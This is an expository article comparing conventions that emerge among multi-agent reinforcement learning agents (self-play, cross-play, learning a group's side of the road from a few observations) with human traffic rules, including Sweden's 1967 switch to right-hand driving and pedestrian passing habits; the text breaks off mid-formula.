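# Do learning agents invent rules of the road? Emergent conventions in multi-agent learning compared with human traffic rules

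## What a convention is and how artificial agents learn one

Multi-agent learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn at the same time in a shared world, so what works for one depends on what the others do. People on roads and pavements face the same dependence and manage it with shared rules. Some of these rules are arbitrary, such as which side of the road to drive on, while others, such as stopping for a pedestrian, are not. Researchers now train simulated cars, robots and language models in groups, often without giving them any such rules, and study which regularities emerge. It is still unclear how closely those regularities resemble human traffic rules, and whether they still work when an agent meets someone from outside its group.

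### Two drivers on an unmarked road

Two drivers approach each other on a road with no centre line. Each can keep to their right or their left. If both make the same choice, they pass safely. If one keeps right and the other left, they end up on the same strip of road and collide. In this example, a safe pass is worth 1 to each driver and a collision is worth −5. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) used these values for reaching a goal and hitting another agent in a simulated traffic game.

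| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| **A keeps left** | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game: the parties do best by matching their choices, and there is more than one way to match. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. When both drivers keep right, either one who switches alone falls from 1 to −5, and the same holds when both keep left, so the table has two equilibria and they are equally good. (If drivers may also choose at random, there is a third, in which both toss a coin and average −2, but the slightest lean to one side upsets it.)

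Now suppose that a driver meets many others, of whom a share *p* keep right. Keeping right earns an average of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−5), or 6*p* − 5, per meeting, and keeping left earns 1 − 6*p*. Keeping right is better when 12*p* > 6, which means that more than half of the others keep right. The size of the crash penalty does not change that threshold, but it does affect how badly drivers do when the others are divided. If 60% keep right, keeping right is the better choice but still earns −1.4 per meeting, and it breaks even only when five in six of the others keep right.

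### Lewis's definition

The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention on games of this kind. In his 1969 book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, he listed five conditions for calling a regularity in a group's behaviour a convention. Applied to driving on the right, they come to this:

1. every driver keeps right;
2. every driver expects the others to keep right;
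3. the drivers rank the possible combinations of choices in roughly the same way;
4. each driver prefers that all keep right, provided that all the others, or all but one, do;
5. each driver would prefer that all keep left, if all the others, or all but one, did that instead.

Lewis added that all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. His final definition allows occasional exceptions.

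The fourth condition is stronger than equilibrium. In an equilibrium, a driver has no reason to change sides. Under a Lewis convention, the driver also wants the other driver not to change sides, because a mistake by either wrecks both cars. The fifth condition requires the convention to be arbitrary.

Philosophers have objected to nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and two of the objections matter for machines. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the common-knowledge requirement. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because with similar effort they could have learned another that served them as well. On this view, a convention can be arbitrary without anyone realizing it. There is little reason to think the network that steers a simulated car has beliefs about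 what other drivers know, so Lewis's full definition would exclude most of what such networks do. In a looser sense that fits both people and networks, a convention is a regularity that each member of a group follows because the others do, where another regularity would have served as well.

Conventions in this sense can form without much reasoning. Brian Skyrms studied them with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that do better than average become more common. In certain signalling games, his model populations almost always reached a shared code, and which one depended on chance differences at the start.

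### Conventions, norms and laws

Stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk is a different sort of rule, because the driver would save a few seconds by driving on while the pedestrian waits. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses self-interest to distinguish conventions from social norms. She counts traffic rules as conventions because following them does not conflict with self-interest, whereas following social norms often does. On her account, groups need norms where people's interests conflict but they can still gain jointly, and a person who no longer expects enough others to comply goes back to behaving selfishly.

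She had in mind rules like keeping to one side, while the crosswalk falls under her second heading. A norm is a rule that some would gain by breaking, so it depends on disapproval, a penalty or, for an artificial agent, a term in its training reward.

A law differs from both because an authority writes it down and attaches formal sanctions. The traffic code includes rules that nearly all drivers would follow anyway, such as keeping right, and rules that some would not, such as yielding at the crosswalk. If a town stopped issuing fines, one would expect drivers to continue keeping right but to yield less often.

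Conventions and norms overlap. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people reproach someone who acts against both their wishes and his own, as a driver on the wrong side does. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows a tendency but leaves open whether a convention must carry any "ought". *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) describes norms as conventions backed by social regulation or the threat of sanction, but treats the two words as interchangeable in its simulations. That is harmless in a model of how a habit spreads, but it would be a mistake when designing a reward. In the two-driver game, a penalty for collisions is enough to make agents settle on a side, but it gives a car no reason to stop for a pedestrian waiting safely at the kerb, so the designer has to include courtesy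 in the reward.

### How an agent learns to keep right

Reinforcement learning is trial and error for a numerical score. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number defined by its designers. Its policy, now usually a neural network, maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator in which each car observes its own speed and goal, nearby vehicles and the nearby road. Ten times a second, the policy picks a small change of position and heading. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road, and no term in it depends on which side of the road the car drives on.

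Self-play is training in which an agent's partners are copies of itself or learn alongside it. In the two-driver game, suppose both drivers use the same policy, which is to keep right with probability *q*. They match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so the average payoff is 1 − 12*q*(1 − *q*). The payoff is lowest at *q* = 0.5, where it is −2, and rises faster the further *q* moves from 0.5 in either direction. It is −1.88 at *q* = 0.6, −0.08 at 0.9, and 1 when both drivers always keep right. Training therefore ends at *q* = 1 or *q* = 0. If it starts near the middle, chance in the first few rounds decides which, and a second run with fresh random numbers may well end on the other side. This happened among Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated drivers, where some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right.

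### What a score in self-play shows

Both of those runs finish with a perfect score of 1 per meeting, but if a driver from the first meets a driver from the second, each gets −5. Testing agents from separate training runs together is called cross-play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that learn by self-play to swerve around each other. Each run settles on left or right at random, so robots from independent runs crash half the time. With the payoffs above, that gives an average of −2, the same as two drivers would get by tossing coins to choose sides.

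Self-play earned its reputation in chess, Go and poker. It works there because in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so a player that has fully converged on one is safe against any opponent. Coordination games lack that property, so self-play can fail in them. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two conventions incompatible if swapping a member of one group into the other leaves a combination that is no longer an equilibrium. Each convention works within its own group but fails when members of the two groups meet. A high score in self-play therefore shows only that an agent suits the partners it trained with.

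Agents can score far higher when paired with themselves than with other agents trained the same way. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with one self-play method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must rely on hints. Out of a maximum of 25 points, the agents averaged 23.97 when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. One agent used a hint about a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

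In the same paper, twenty members of a board-game club played with an agent that two of the same researchers had trained by self-play for an earlier paper. The agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents from training runs that differed only in their random seed. With people it scored 9.15, and 85% of those games ended early because the pair had used up their lives. Good scores with agents from near-identical training runs are therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with other kinds of partners.

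More recent work treats these as separate measurements. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) pair every policy in a collection with every other and record the scores in a cross-play matrix, whose diagonal holds the self-play scores. Policies that do well with the same partners form a cluster, and each cluster counts as a convention. For four runs of the two-driver game, two on each side of the road, the matrix would contain two blocks of 1s and −5 everywhere else. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses self-play only to check internal consistency. It tests for human driving conventions by log replay, in which the other vehicles repeat recorded human movements without reacting to the tested car.

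Independent runs do not always diverge. Wang and colleagues paired drivers from five runs in all 25 combinations and found that drivers from different runs did about as well together as drivers from the same run. At the most successful stage of training for Singapore, 94.3% of drivers reached their goals in both cases. They attribute this to every run starting from the same policy, which was learned by imitating human driving, and to training that penalised departures from it. The runs also shared a map, so chance differences in training had much less opportunity to lead them to different conventions.

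### One network in every car

In many driving simulations, a single neural network controls every car, and each car acts on its own observations. This is called a shared policy. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to work by Tan in 1993 and its use with deep networks to 2017. The approach is efficient because the network does not grow with the number of cars and learns from the experience of all of them. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow, a large self-play driving system, used one policy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, with extra input variables to produce differences in behaviour. *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that keeping one network common to all agents is often not feasible outside simulation.

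A shared policy seriously complicates the question of whether agents invent conventions. Copies of a network that always veers right will never meet head-on, so an observer would record perfect agreement even though no separate minds have agreed on anything. A person who takes a car from France to England changes sides, whereas a network trained into a fixed habit of veering right will keep doing so among drivers who keep left. Veering right was rewarded during training because the others did it, but the finished policy may no longer depend on what others do. Only a test with different partners can show whether it does.

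Cars that share a policy can still behave differently because they observe different things. This matters when they need to take different roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dropped phone call, where one person must ring back while the other waits, and each would rather wait. Two cars at a one-lane bridge face the same problem. If two copies of one network receive identical observations and choose without randomness, they both go or both wait. They need some visible difference, such as which car is nearer the bridge, to take different roles. Cars that share a network therefore agree on a side of the road automatically, but they still have to learn to take turns. Evidence that a group has formed a convention is stronger when each member has its own network.

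### When two conventions share a road

When vehicles from several firms share a road, agents from separate training runs meet, a case that Hu and colleagues raised in 2020. Suppose that 10% of the agents in a large population keep left, the rest keep right, and they meet at random. A meeting is mismatched if one agent keeps left and the other keeps right, which happens in 18% of meetings (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Each keep-left agent is mismatched in 90% of its meetings, compared with 10% for each keep-right agent.

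| Share keeping left | Mismatched meetings | Average payoff, all agents | Payoff of a keep-left agent | Payoff of a keep-right agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.88 | −4.94 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 18% | −0.08 | −4.40 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 42% | −1.52 | −3.20 | −0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

When one agent in ten keeps left, the average falls from 1 to just below zero, a little over a third of the way to the −2 of a population with no convention. The keep-left agents would do far better if they switched, as people in their place presumably would, but they cannot because they are no longer learning. The top row shows a newly deployed agent with the wrong habit. It crashes in 99 meetings out of 100, yet the average over all meetings is 0.88, close to perfect.

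## How people came to keep to one side, on roads and on foot

Countries have split over which side to keep to, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated drivers did. People drive on the right in 165 countries and territories and on the left in 75, where about a third of the world's people live. Most drivers rarely meet anyone who learned the other rule, except near borders. Growing border traffic was one reason Sweden switched from left to right in September 1967.

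### Laws and legends

Nobody knows for certain why some countries chose left and others right. In *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, the American highway official David Baldwin repeats two stories, without citing a document for either. In one, horsemen chose the side that left the sword hand free. In the other, coachmen who sat on the coach kept left, while postilions, who rode one of the horses, kept right. Baldwin is sure that right-handedness influenced the choice, but it sometimes favored left and sometimes right, so it cannot explain which side a particular country chose.

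Baldwin dates the first known law on keeping to one side to 1736, in Saxony, and an English one to 1756. Popular Science, in a history of the Swedish change, dates Sweden's first ordinance on keeping left to 1734, which would make it older than the Saxon law. Denmark officially adopted keeping right in 1793. These dates don't show how people drove before each law, so a statute may have created the rule in one place and written down an existing habit in another. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, allows for both, since some norms come from edicts and others grow out of local custom. He adds that people carry rules over from one kind of interaction to a similar one, which may be relevant to how people walk on pavements.

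Countries continued to change sides into the twenty-first century. Canada did so in 1922, Portugal in 1929, Argentina in 1945 and Ethiopia in 1964. Okinawa had driven on the right since 1945, when it came under American control, and returned to the left in 1978. Samoa moved from right to left in 2009. In Sweden, Iceland and Okinawa, everyone changed on a single appointed day.

### How a convention can form by itself

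The economist H. Peyton Young asked how drivers could come to keep to the same side of the road if no authority chose one for them. In *The Economics of Convention* (1996), he imagines two drivers who, without a convention, have to get out and negotiate every time they meet. His model, set out in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), requires no common knowledge and very little rationality.

The game repeats many times with different players. Before each round, a player learns what happened in a few recent rounds, assumes that people will keep behaving that way, and chooses the best reply. Players occasionally make mistakes. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) summarises a version in which each player sees *k* plays drawn at random from the last *m*. In a broad class of games that includes the two-driver game, play settles on a convention from any starting point if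 nobody makes mistakes and *k* is small enough compared with *m*.

This works only if players are partly ignorant. Bokrantz describes a game in which one player should yield and the other should go, and each does slightly better by going. If both have seen the whole record and it contains only failures, they draw the same conclusion and fail again, forever. Players who have seen different parts of the record can draw different conclusions. Two copies of one neural network with identical observations get stuck for the same reason as players who have both seen everything.

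A village of ten drivers is enough to show how the process runs. One at a time, in random order, a driver reconsiders which side to keep to, asks three of the other nine what they do, and follows the majority, which is the best reply in the two-driver game. If only one driver keeps left, nobody can find two left-keepers in a sample of three, so the odd one out eventually moves over. If two keep left, a right-keeping driver happens to ask both of them one time in twelve, and then joins them. When nobody makes mistakes, the outcome depends on the start and on luck:

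| Drivers keeping left at the start | Chance that all ten end up on the left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 5 | 50% |

Once all ten agree, they keep to that side. If a driver who reconsiders picks the wrong side by mistake 2% of the time, at least nine of the ten still agree almost 98% of the time, but the village eventually switches sides. Starting with everyone on the right, the drivers make about 8,400 decisions on average before everyone is on the left, which takes a little over two years if each driver reconsiders once a day. The switch itself, counted from the last moment when all ten kept right, takes less than a week.

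A switch starts only when two mistakes happen close together, so halving the error rate to 1% roughly quadruples the wait, to more than nine years. The wait also grows steeply with the number of drivers, so a country with two million vehicles would practically never change sides by accident.

Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, calls this pattern punctuated equilibrium, in which rapid shifts interrupt long periods without change. The model also implies that communities with little contact can end up with different rules even if they are alike in every other way. Driving on the left and driving on the right are equally good, so the model favours neither. When one convention is better than another, the model selects, in the long run, the one that is less risky for a player who is unsure what others will do, even if the other would be better for everyone.

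Some experimental evidence supports the model, though not from roads. Young describes an experiment by Gallo in which six people repeatedly bargained with a computerised seller over 17 tokens, after seeing a sample of the seller's earlier demands. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six came to demand the same amount for four rounds running, after an average of 33 rounds. Buyers with more information also demanded about 10% more, as the theory predicts. But the seller was programmed to follow the model, including a 5% error rate, and Young notes that it would be useful to know how often the human players departed from the best reply, a rate that strongly affects the waiting times in the village.

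### Why Sweden could not drift to the right

In the 1950s, Swedes drove on the left, but almost all their cars also had the steering wheel on the left, because of international trade and customer demand. Drivers therefore sat next to the kerb and had a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking, which made driving on the left a worse convention for Sweden than driving on the right.

The two-driver game shows why this did not lead people to switch. Suppose a safe pass is worth 1 on the right and only 0.7 on the left, while a head-on collision is still worth −5 to each driver. A driver then does better on the right once about 49% of the others keep right, instead of 50%. The village drivers, who ask three neighbours, would behave as before. Everyone would gain if all drivers moved to the right together, but the better payoff there hardly affects the choice of a driver deciding alone.

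In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left, but in May 1963 parliament voted almost six to one to switch to the right. Baldwin reports that 1.5 million vehicles crossed the border in 1955 and that officials expected 15 to 20 million in 1970. Accidents involving Swedish vehicles abroad and foreign vehicles in Sweden were rising faster than the number of crossings, and officials assumed the difference in rules was the cause.

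The cost of changing sides rose as Sweden delayed. Officials put it at 16 million kronor in 1943 and 215 million in 1959, and by 1967 it was over 600 million, about $120 million at the time. Slightly more than half was spent on buses, trams and other vehicles. Every bus built before 1963 had its doors on the left, which would now open into the traffic. About 40% was spent on roads and traffic controls. A special vehicle tax covered most of the total.

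### Preparing eight million people

A national commission ran the change, advised by researchers. The researchers found that drivers should not practise driving on the right beforehand. In simulations, people who drove on the left, then on the right, then on the left again made more mistakes than people who had never tried the right. A survey of Swedes who had driven abroad suggested the same. The commission therefore concentrated its effort on the days just before the change and the weeks after it, and chose a date one week into the school year so that teachers could help.

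Crews installed or replaced about 220,000 signs and altered about 800 traffic signals. Road markings were harder, because the old and new ones had to be on the asphalt at the same time. The old markings were yellow, so the authorities painted the new ones white and told drivers to obey yellow until the changeover and white afterward. They left some arrows without heads until the last moment.

The planners worried about pedestrians at least as much as about drivers. Photographs showed that 70% of people looked right before stepping off the kerb, the correct direction when traffic keeps left, and only 15% looked left. According to Popular Science, the publicity that followed included a 32-page pamphlet for every household, cartoons in which Donald Duck taught children to look left, and a song, "Keep to the right, Svensson", that reached number five in the charts.

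On Sunday 3 September 1967, most of Sweden stopped traffic for five hours, and Stockholm for 28. Drivers already on the road had to stop at 4:50 in the morning, cross to the other side, and wait until five to set off again. The speed limit in towns dropped that morning from 50 km/h to 40. On ordinary roads outside towns, it was lowered to 60 for the first two days. Some onlookers clapped and cheered as the cars changed sides.

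### What happened to accidents

Sweden recorded 157 accidents that day, far fewer than usual, and only a few were serious. Over the first two months, according to Baldwin, fatal accidents were well below the seasonal average, while total accidents were about average. Injuries to cyclists and moped riders were above average in the first few weeks. Traffic had fallen very slightly, too little to explain the drop in deaths.

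Popular Science compares Sweden's 1,077 road deaths in 1967 with 1,313 in 1965, a fall of 18%. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of switching to the right, since Swedes drove on the left for the first eight months of 1967. Deaths rose in the following years, though deaths per 100,000 cars continued to fall.

One explanation for the early fall is fear. Christina Rudin-Brown, a specialist in how people adapt to safety measures, told Popular Science that every driver was expecting others to make mistakes. Someone who turned into the wrong lane would meet drivers who were ready for it. This protection would disappear as drivers relaxed, which is consistent with a temporary fall. The lower speed limits would also have contributed, and the authorities began to raise them within two months.

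Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, argues that the better view had a lasting benefit. Economists often judge a reform by finding a weighted mix of other countries that resembled the reforming country beforehand, then comparing them afterwards. Roesel reversed this method. He matched Sweden to a mix of other European countries after 1967, when they all drove on the right in cars with the wheel on the left, and used the match to estimate what Sweden's earlier accident figures would have been if it had already driven on the right. He concluded that right-hand traffic reduced the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30%, and that an earlier change would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966.

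Comparing Sweden with other countries helps because road deaths peaked around 1970 in many highly motorised countries (Brüde and Elvik, 2014, *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*). In a simple before-and-after comparison within Sweden, that turning point could look like an effect of the switch. But Roesel's estimate would also include the effect of anything else that made Sweden safer relative to the other countries at about the same time, such as the trials of different speed limits for different classes of road that Sweden began in 1968. Roesel told Popular Science that the switch, rather than lower speeds or other measures, was the likely cause.

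Fear can explain why the first weeks were unusually safe, and the better view can explain why driving could remain safer per car after the fear had gone. Rudin-Brown adds that drivers who feel safer tend to drive faster, which would have offset some of the gain.

The new convention took hold at once, but the old habit persisted. A survey for the commission found that the average driver had slipped back to left-hand driving at least once. In late October, about twice as many pedestrians were looking the wrong way first as before the change. The drivers in Young's model have no old habits to overcome, because they respond only to what they have recently seen. People follow a rule partly because they have followed it before, so Hodgson and Knudsen (2003) made habit a central part of the simulated traffic in *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*.

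### Passing on foot

Pedestrians also favour a side, though the law regulates them much less than drivers. In a 2009 experiment by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues, pairs of people walked towards each other in a narrow corridor and had to avoid colliding. According to *Virtual Sensing and Virtual Reality*, a review of methods in crowd research, 81% preferred to pass on the right. In a virtual copy of the corridor, where participants met as avatars, 95% did.

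The preference does not appear when people walk around a stationary obstacle. If it came from the body, for example from a stronger leg, one would expect it there too. The preference seems to depend on what people expect another person to do.

People do have small bodily biases. *Spontaneous emergence of counterclockwise vortex motion in assemblies of pedestrians* reports that a crowd roaming in an enclosure came to circulate counterclockwise. Its explanation, which is still debated, starts from a bias in individuals. About 60% of those who walked alone straight up to a wall turned the same way. A bias of that size could push an undecided population towards one side, just as a lucky start does in the village.

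It could not explain why countries differ. *ACME* (2026), a dataset for training robots to move among people, lists the United States, Spain and Germany among the countries where people walk on the right, and Singapore, Japan and India among those where they walk on the left. It presents these habits as well known and does not measure them. In all six countries, people walk on the same side as they drive. They may have carried the rule from the road to the pavement, as Young's third route would suggest, but the match in these six countries could also come from an older custom that shaped both.

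On a busy street, people form lanes even without a preferred side. *Traffic Instabilities in Self-Organized Pedestrian Crowds* (Moussaïd, Guillot and colleagues, 2012) describes how two crowds walking in opposite directions separate, with no outside control, into lanes in which everyone heads the same way. A person who steps aside for someone coming the other way is likely to end up behind someone going the same way, and stays there because there is less to avoid. *Robust spatial self-organization in crowds of asynchronous pedestrians* notes that these lanes make traffic flow more efficiently. Lanes form as long as people avoid collisions, but a shared side preference also lets people agree on where the lanes will be. This helps most when two people meet with no crowd to follow.

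Meetings between people walking in opposite directions are hard to study outside a laboratory. *Comparing Visual Motion Patterns for Pedestrian Guidance with Multi-Display Signage* (2026) describes an attempt to influence which side people passed on by showing moving stripes on displays in a public space. People were walking in both directions in only 2% to 9% of the video frames that had anyone in them.

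### When both people step the same way

Sometimes two people meet head-on, step to the same side, correct themselves at the same moment, and block each other again. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) simulates this on a pavement 2.5 metres wide. Each walker has a planned path for the next seven seconds and a set of probabilities for where the other will go. If the risk of coming too close exceeds a personal threshold, the walker makes a new plan. Walkers judge each other only by movement and need about half a second to register a change, so each may be dodging a path the other has already abandoned.

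Siebinga ran five situations 100 times each and counted a stand-off whenever both walkers switched sides at least twice.

| Situation | Stand-offs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical walkers, exactly head-on | 6 | 2 |
| Each starts 10 cm off centre, on opposite sides | 0 | 0 |
| One tolerates less risk than the other | 0 | 0 |
| Both expect to pass on the right | 3 | 0 |
| One expects right, the other left | 26 | 25 |

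Any small difference between the walkers prevented the problem, because it settled who would move where. Walkers with opposite expectations did far worse than walkers with none. Shared expectations appeared to reduce stand-offs from 6 to 3, but that difference is too small to distinguish from chance with this number of runs. The simulation therefore gives much stronger evidence that mismatched conventions do harm than that matching ones help.

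No one has checked the model against real stand-offs. Siebinga found none reported in earlier data on how pedestrians move, and one researcher tried to produce them in a laboratory and failed. Siebinga acknowledges that the number of collisions is also unrealistic, because people in a bad stand-off would wave each other through or say "After you!", which the simulated walkers cannot do.

### What supports a human rule

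Besides gestures and the regularity itself, people also have common knowledge, which Lewis required. Collins, in the blog post *Spontaneous order*, quotes an argument that English drivers steer left because each has seen that people generally do and can assume that the others have seen it too. Young's drivers manage without common knowledge, but Sweden could hardly have changed sides without it. At five o'clock that Sunday morning, every precedent a driver could remember from Swedish roads was for keeping left. The pamphlets, the song and the ten-minute halt gave drivers a reason to believe that everyone else would ignore those precedents too.

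White lines, arrows, the position of signs and the doors of buses also show which side to take, even to a visitor who has never watched the locals drive. These physical features help keep the convention in place, and changing them made up most of the cost when Sweden switched sides.

In an experiment by Nummenmaa and colleagues, cited by Siebinga, people who met an animated pedestrian tended to look and walk to the side opposite its gaze. A glance can therefore settle which side each person takes before either has changed course.

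Enforcement matters less for keeping to one side than for rules about who goes first. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* uses keeping to one side as its classic example of a self-enforcing rule. When Sweden changed sides, it also changed its basic priority rule, so that drivers had to yield to vehicles on the right instead of the left, and the authorities announced that they would apply the new priority rule much more strictly than the old one. Young adds that people often obey norms when nobody is watching, because they would think worse of themselves if they didn't.

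People also plan for others to forget the rule. In the first days after the change, nearly 150,000 volunteers with white cuffs stood at both ends of busy Swedish crossings to remind pedestrians where the cars would come from. They had no police powers. One Swedish psychologist thought such reminders would be useful for a long time, because some people in the country would still have left-hand reflexes until 2020.

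## Simulated drivers trained for one side of the road

Young's drivers choose a side after seeing what others have recently done, but agents can settle on one with even less information. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) simulated 100 agents that met in random pairs and chose between two actions. Both agents scored 1 if their actions matched and −1 if they differed. Each agent knew only its own past actions and scores, and it switched whenever the other action had a higher total score. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, given enough meetings, such a population is practically certain to reach a convention, which it then never leaves.

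In this game, the rule amounts to the majority rule of the ten-driver village. A driver's total from keeping right is the number of right-keepers minus the number of left-keepers it met while keeping right. Its total from keeping left is the number of left-keepers minus the number of right-keepers it met while keeping left. Subtracting the second total from the first gives all the right-keepers the driver has met minus all the left-keepers, so the driver follows the majority of its past partners without observing which side they choose.

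After 800 meetings, more than 85% of agents agreed in 3,010 of 4,000 runs when they remembered everything, and in 3,298 runs when they wiped their memory at every change of action. Forgetting probably helped because old experience describes a population that has since changed. Shoham and Tennenholtz conceded that designers who know the choice is between left and right can tell every agent to keep right. They had in mind choices that nobody foresees, such as which of two new attachments a factory's robots should all adopt.

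Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, tested whether a population would still agree if its members learned by trial and error and met a different partner each time. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, simulated 225 drivers on a grid, who earned 4 for choosing the same side as their partner and −1 for choosing different sides. The drivers came to share a side, which was left about as often as right. This took about 100 rounds with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and about 50,000 with fictitious play, in which each driver picks the side that would do best against the average of its partners' past choices. Two drivers who never switched sides, one always on the left and one always on the right, did not split the population. In the 2007 study, however, two groups that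 rarely met developed different rules, as Young's model would predict.

### Ten drivers on a grid

In all these models, "left" and "right" are the only two actions, so the agents never have to discover that a road has sides. The drivers that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained could instead move one square in any of four directions or stand still. Ten agents each started at a random edge of a grid. Each agent could see where its goal was and which other agents were nearby, and it received a new goal whenever it reached the old one. The reward was 1 for reaching a goal, with a penalty of 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Keeping to one side of a street takes many such moves, and the agents were not directly rewarded for it.

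Early in training, a driver hits others often. At the full collision penalty, moving earns a net reward only if the driver hits another agent less than once for every five goals it reaches, so standing still is safer. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that agents could get stuck standing still, so they raised the penalty gradually over the first 400,000 of 800,000 training episodes. This gave the agents time to learn to drive before collisions were heavily penalized. If the penalty started at zero, it would have been 0.5 after 40,000 episodes, and a driver could have hit others almost twice per goal and still earned a net reward.

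Lerer and Peysakhovich ran the training 20 times. To see which side each group had learned to use, they averaged the moves at each square of the grid to find the direction of traffic there. They then placed one agent with nine agents from another run. It earned a high reward with its own training partners but a lower one with agents that used the other side.

The training method gives each agent a policy with its own parameters, so ten separate learners had to arrive at matching behaviour, unlike cars that share one network. The same reward also led to opposite results in different runs, so a built-in bias towards one side cannot be the full explanation. But the agents did not control speed or steering, and the grid left open which side to use, unlike most real roads.

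### Learning the local side from 20 observations

A driver that will join an existing group needs to learn that group's side before it arrives. Lerer and Peysakhovich gave it a few observations of the group, each recording a situation and what one of the agents did in it. They then trained a simulated group of ten by self-play, with an extra term in each agent's objective:

objective = expected reward + λ × Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

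Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, and the sum runs over the observations of the group member whose place the agent takes in the simulation. The weight λ was 1. The logarithm is 0 if the policy is certain to take the observed action, −0.69 if it takes that action half the time, and −4.6 if it takes it one time in a hundred. A policy that keeps left therefore scores lower wherever the observations show agents keeping right.

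Self-play combined with 20 observations of the group, two for each of its ten agents, was enough to train an agent to join it. When placed with nine of the group's agents, the new agent earned nearly as much reward as one that had trained with them from the start. Imitation alone failed with the same data because 20 examples cannot teach an agent to find its goals and avoid others. With self-play, the examples only have to show which of two conventions the group uses, since self-play can teach the rest.

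Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the same method in a game with more possible conventions, where a speaker used 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. This allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes. Observations again helped agents match a partner they had not trained with. In another game, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 or step onto a stag together for 5 each. Pairs trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt the stag, because hunting is not worthwhile while the partner is still bad at it. Agents often did learn when given a moderate number of observations of a hunter. Similarly, a Swedish driver before 1967 would have gained nothing by driving on the right while everyone else drove on the left.

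The paper also proves a theorem about when observations help a simpler kind of learner. Two players take turns switching to the best reply to each other's current policy. Observations affect only the starting policy, which copies the group's action in every situation they cover. The theorem assumes that this process always converges. It also assumes that if one player's policy changes only by adopting a convention's action in some situations, the other player's best reply either stays the same or also changes only towards that convention. Under these assumptions, a starting policy that would have led to the group's convention still does so when observations are added, and at least one possible observation redirects to that convention a starting policy that would have led elsewhere.

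The two-driver game meets this condition because a driver who switches to the right gives the other a reason to keep right too. The condition could fail on a road where following the convention halfway is worse than ignoring it. If the other driver keeps left everywhere, the best reply is to keep left too. But if that driver starts keeping right on only some stretches, the best reply may be to stay off the road, which is no closer to keeping right.

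The theorem does not cover the neural network training, which keeps the imitation term in the objective throughout. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that this could create new equilibria, though they saw no sign of the problem in their experiments. For example, if five agents choose between A and B and each earns a point for every other agent that matches it, the only stable outcomes without random choices are all A and all B. If one agent is forced to choose A, it is also stable for the other four to choose B.

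Their method also assumes that the group has settled on one equilibrium. Human drivers vary more than nine fully trained agents, so the result with 20 observations doesn't show how much human data an agent would need to fit in with human drivers.

### From Boston to Singapore

Wang and colleagues studied how a simulated driver trained for one side of the road adapts to a city where people already drive on the other. They used recordings from Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates drivers in 3,200 nine-second recordings of Boston traffic, then trains it further by self-play on maps of Singapore, with the same policy controlling every car. This training uses Singapore's speed limits and a rough figure for its traffic density, but no recordings of how individual people drive there.

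Because the reward is so simple, a car could learn to succeed by driving in ways that no person would. Wang and colleagues therefore use the Boston policy as an anchor policy, a reference that training penalises the agent for departing from. The objective becomes:

objective = reward term − λ × average of *D*(π₀ ‖ π)

*D*(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(*a* | *o*) × log [π₀(*a* | *o*) / π(*a* | *o*)]

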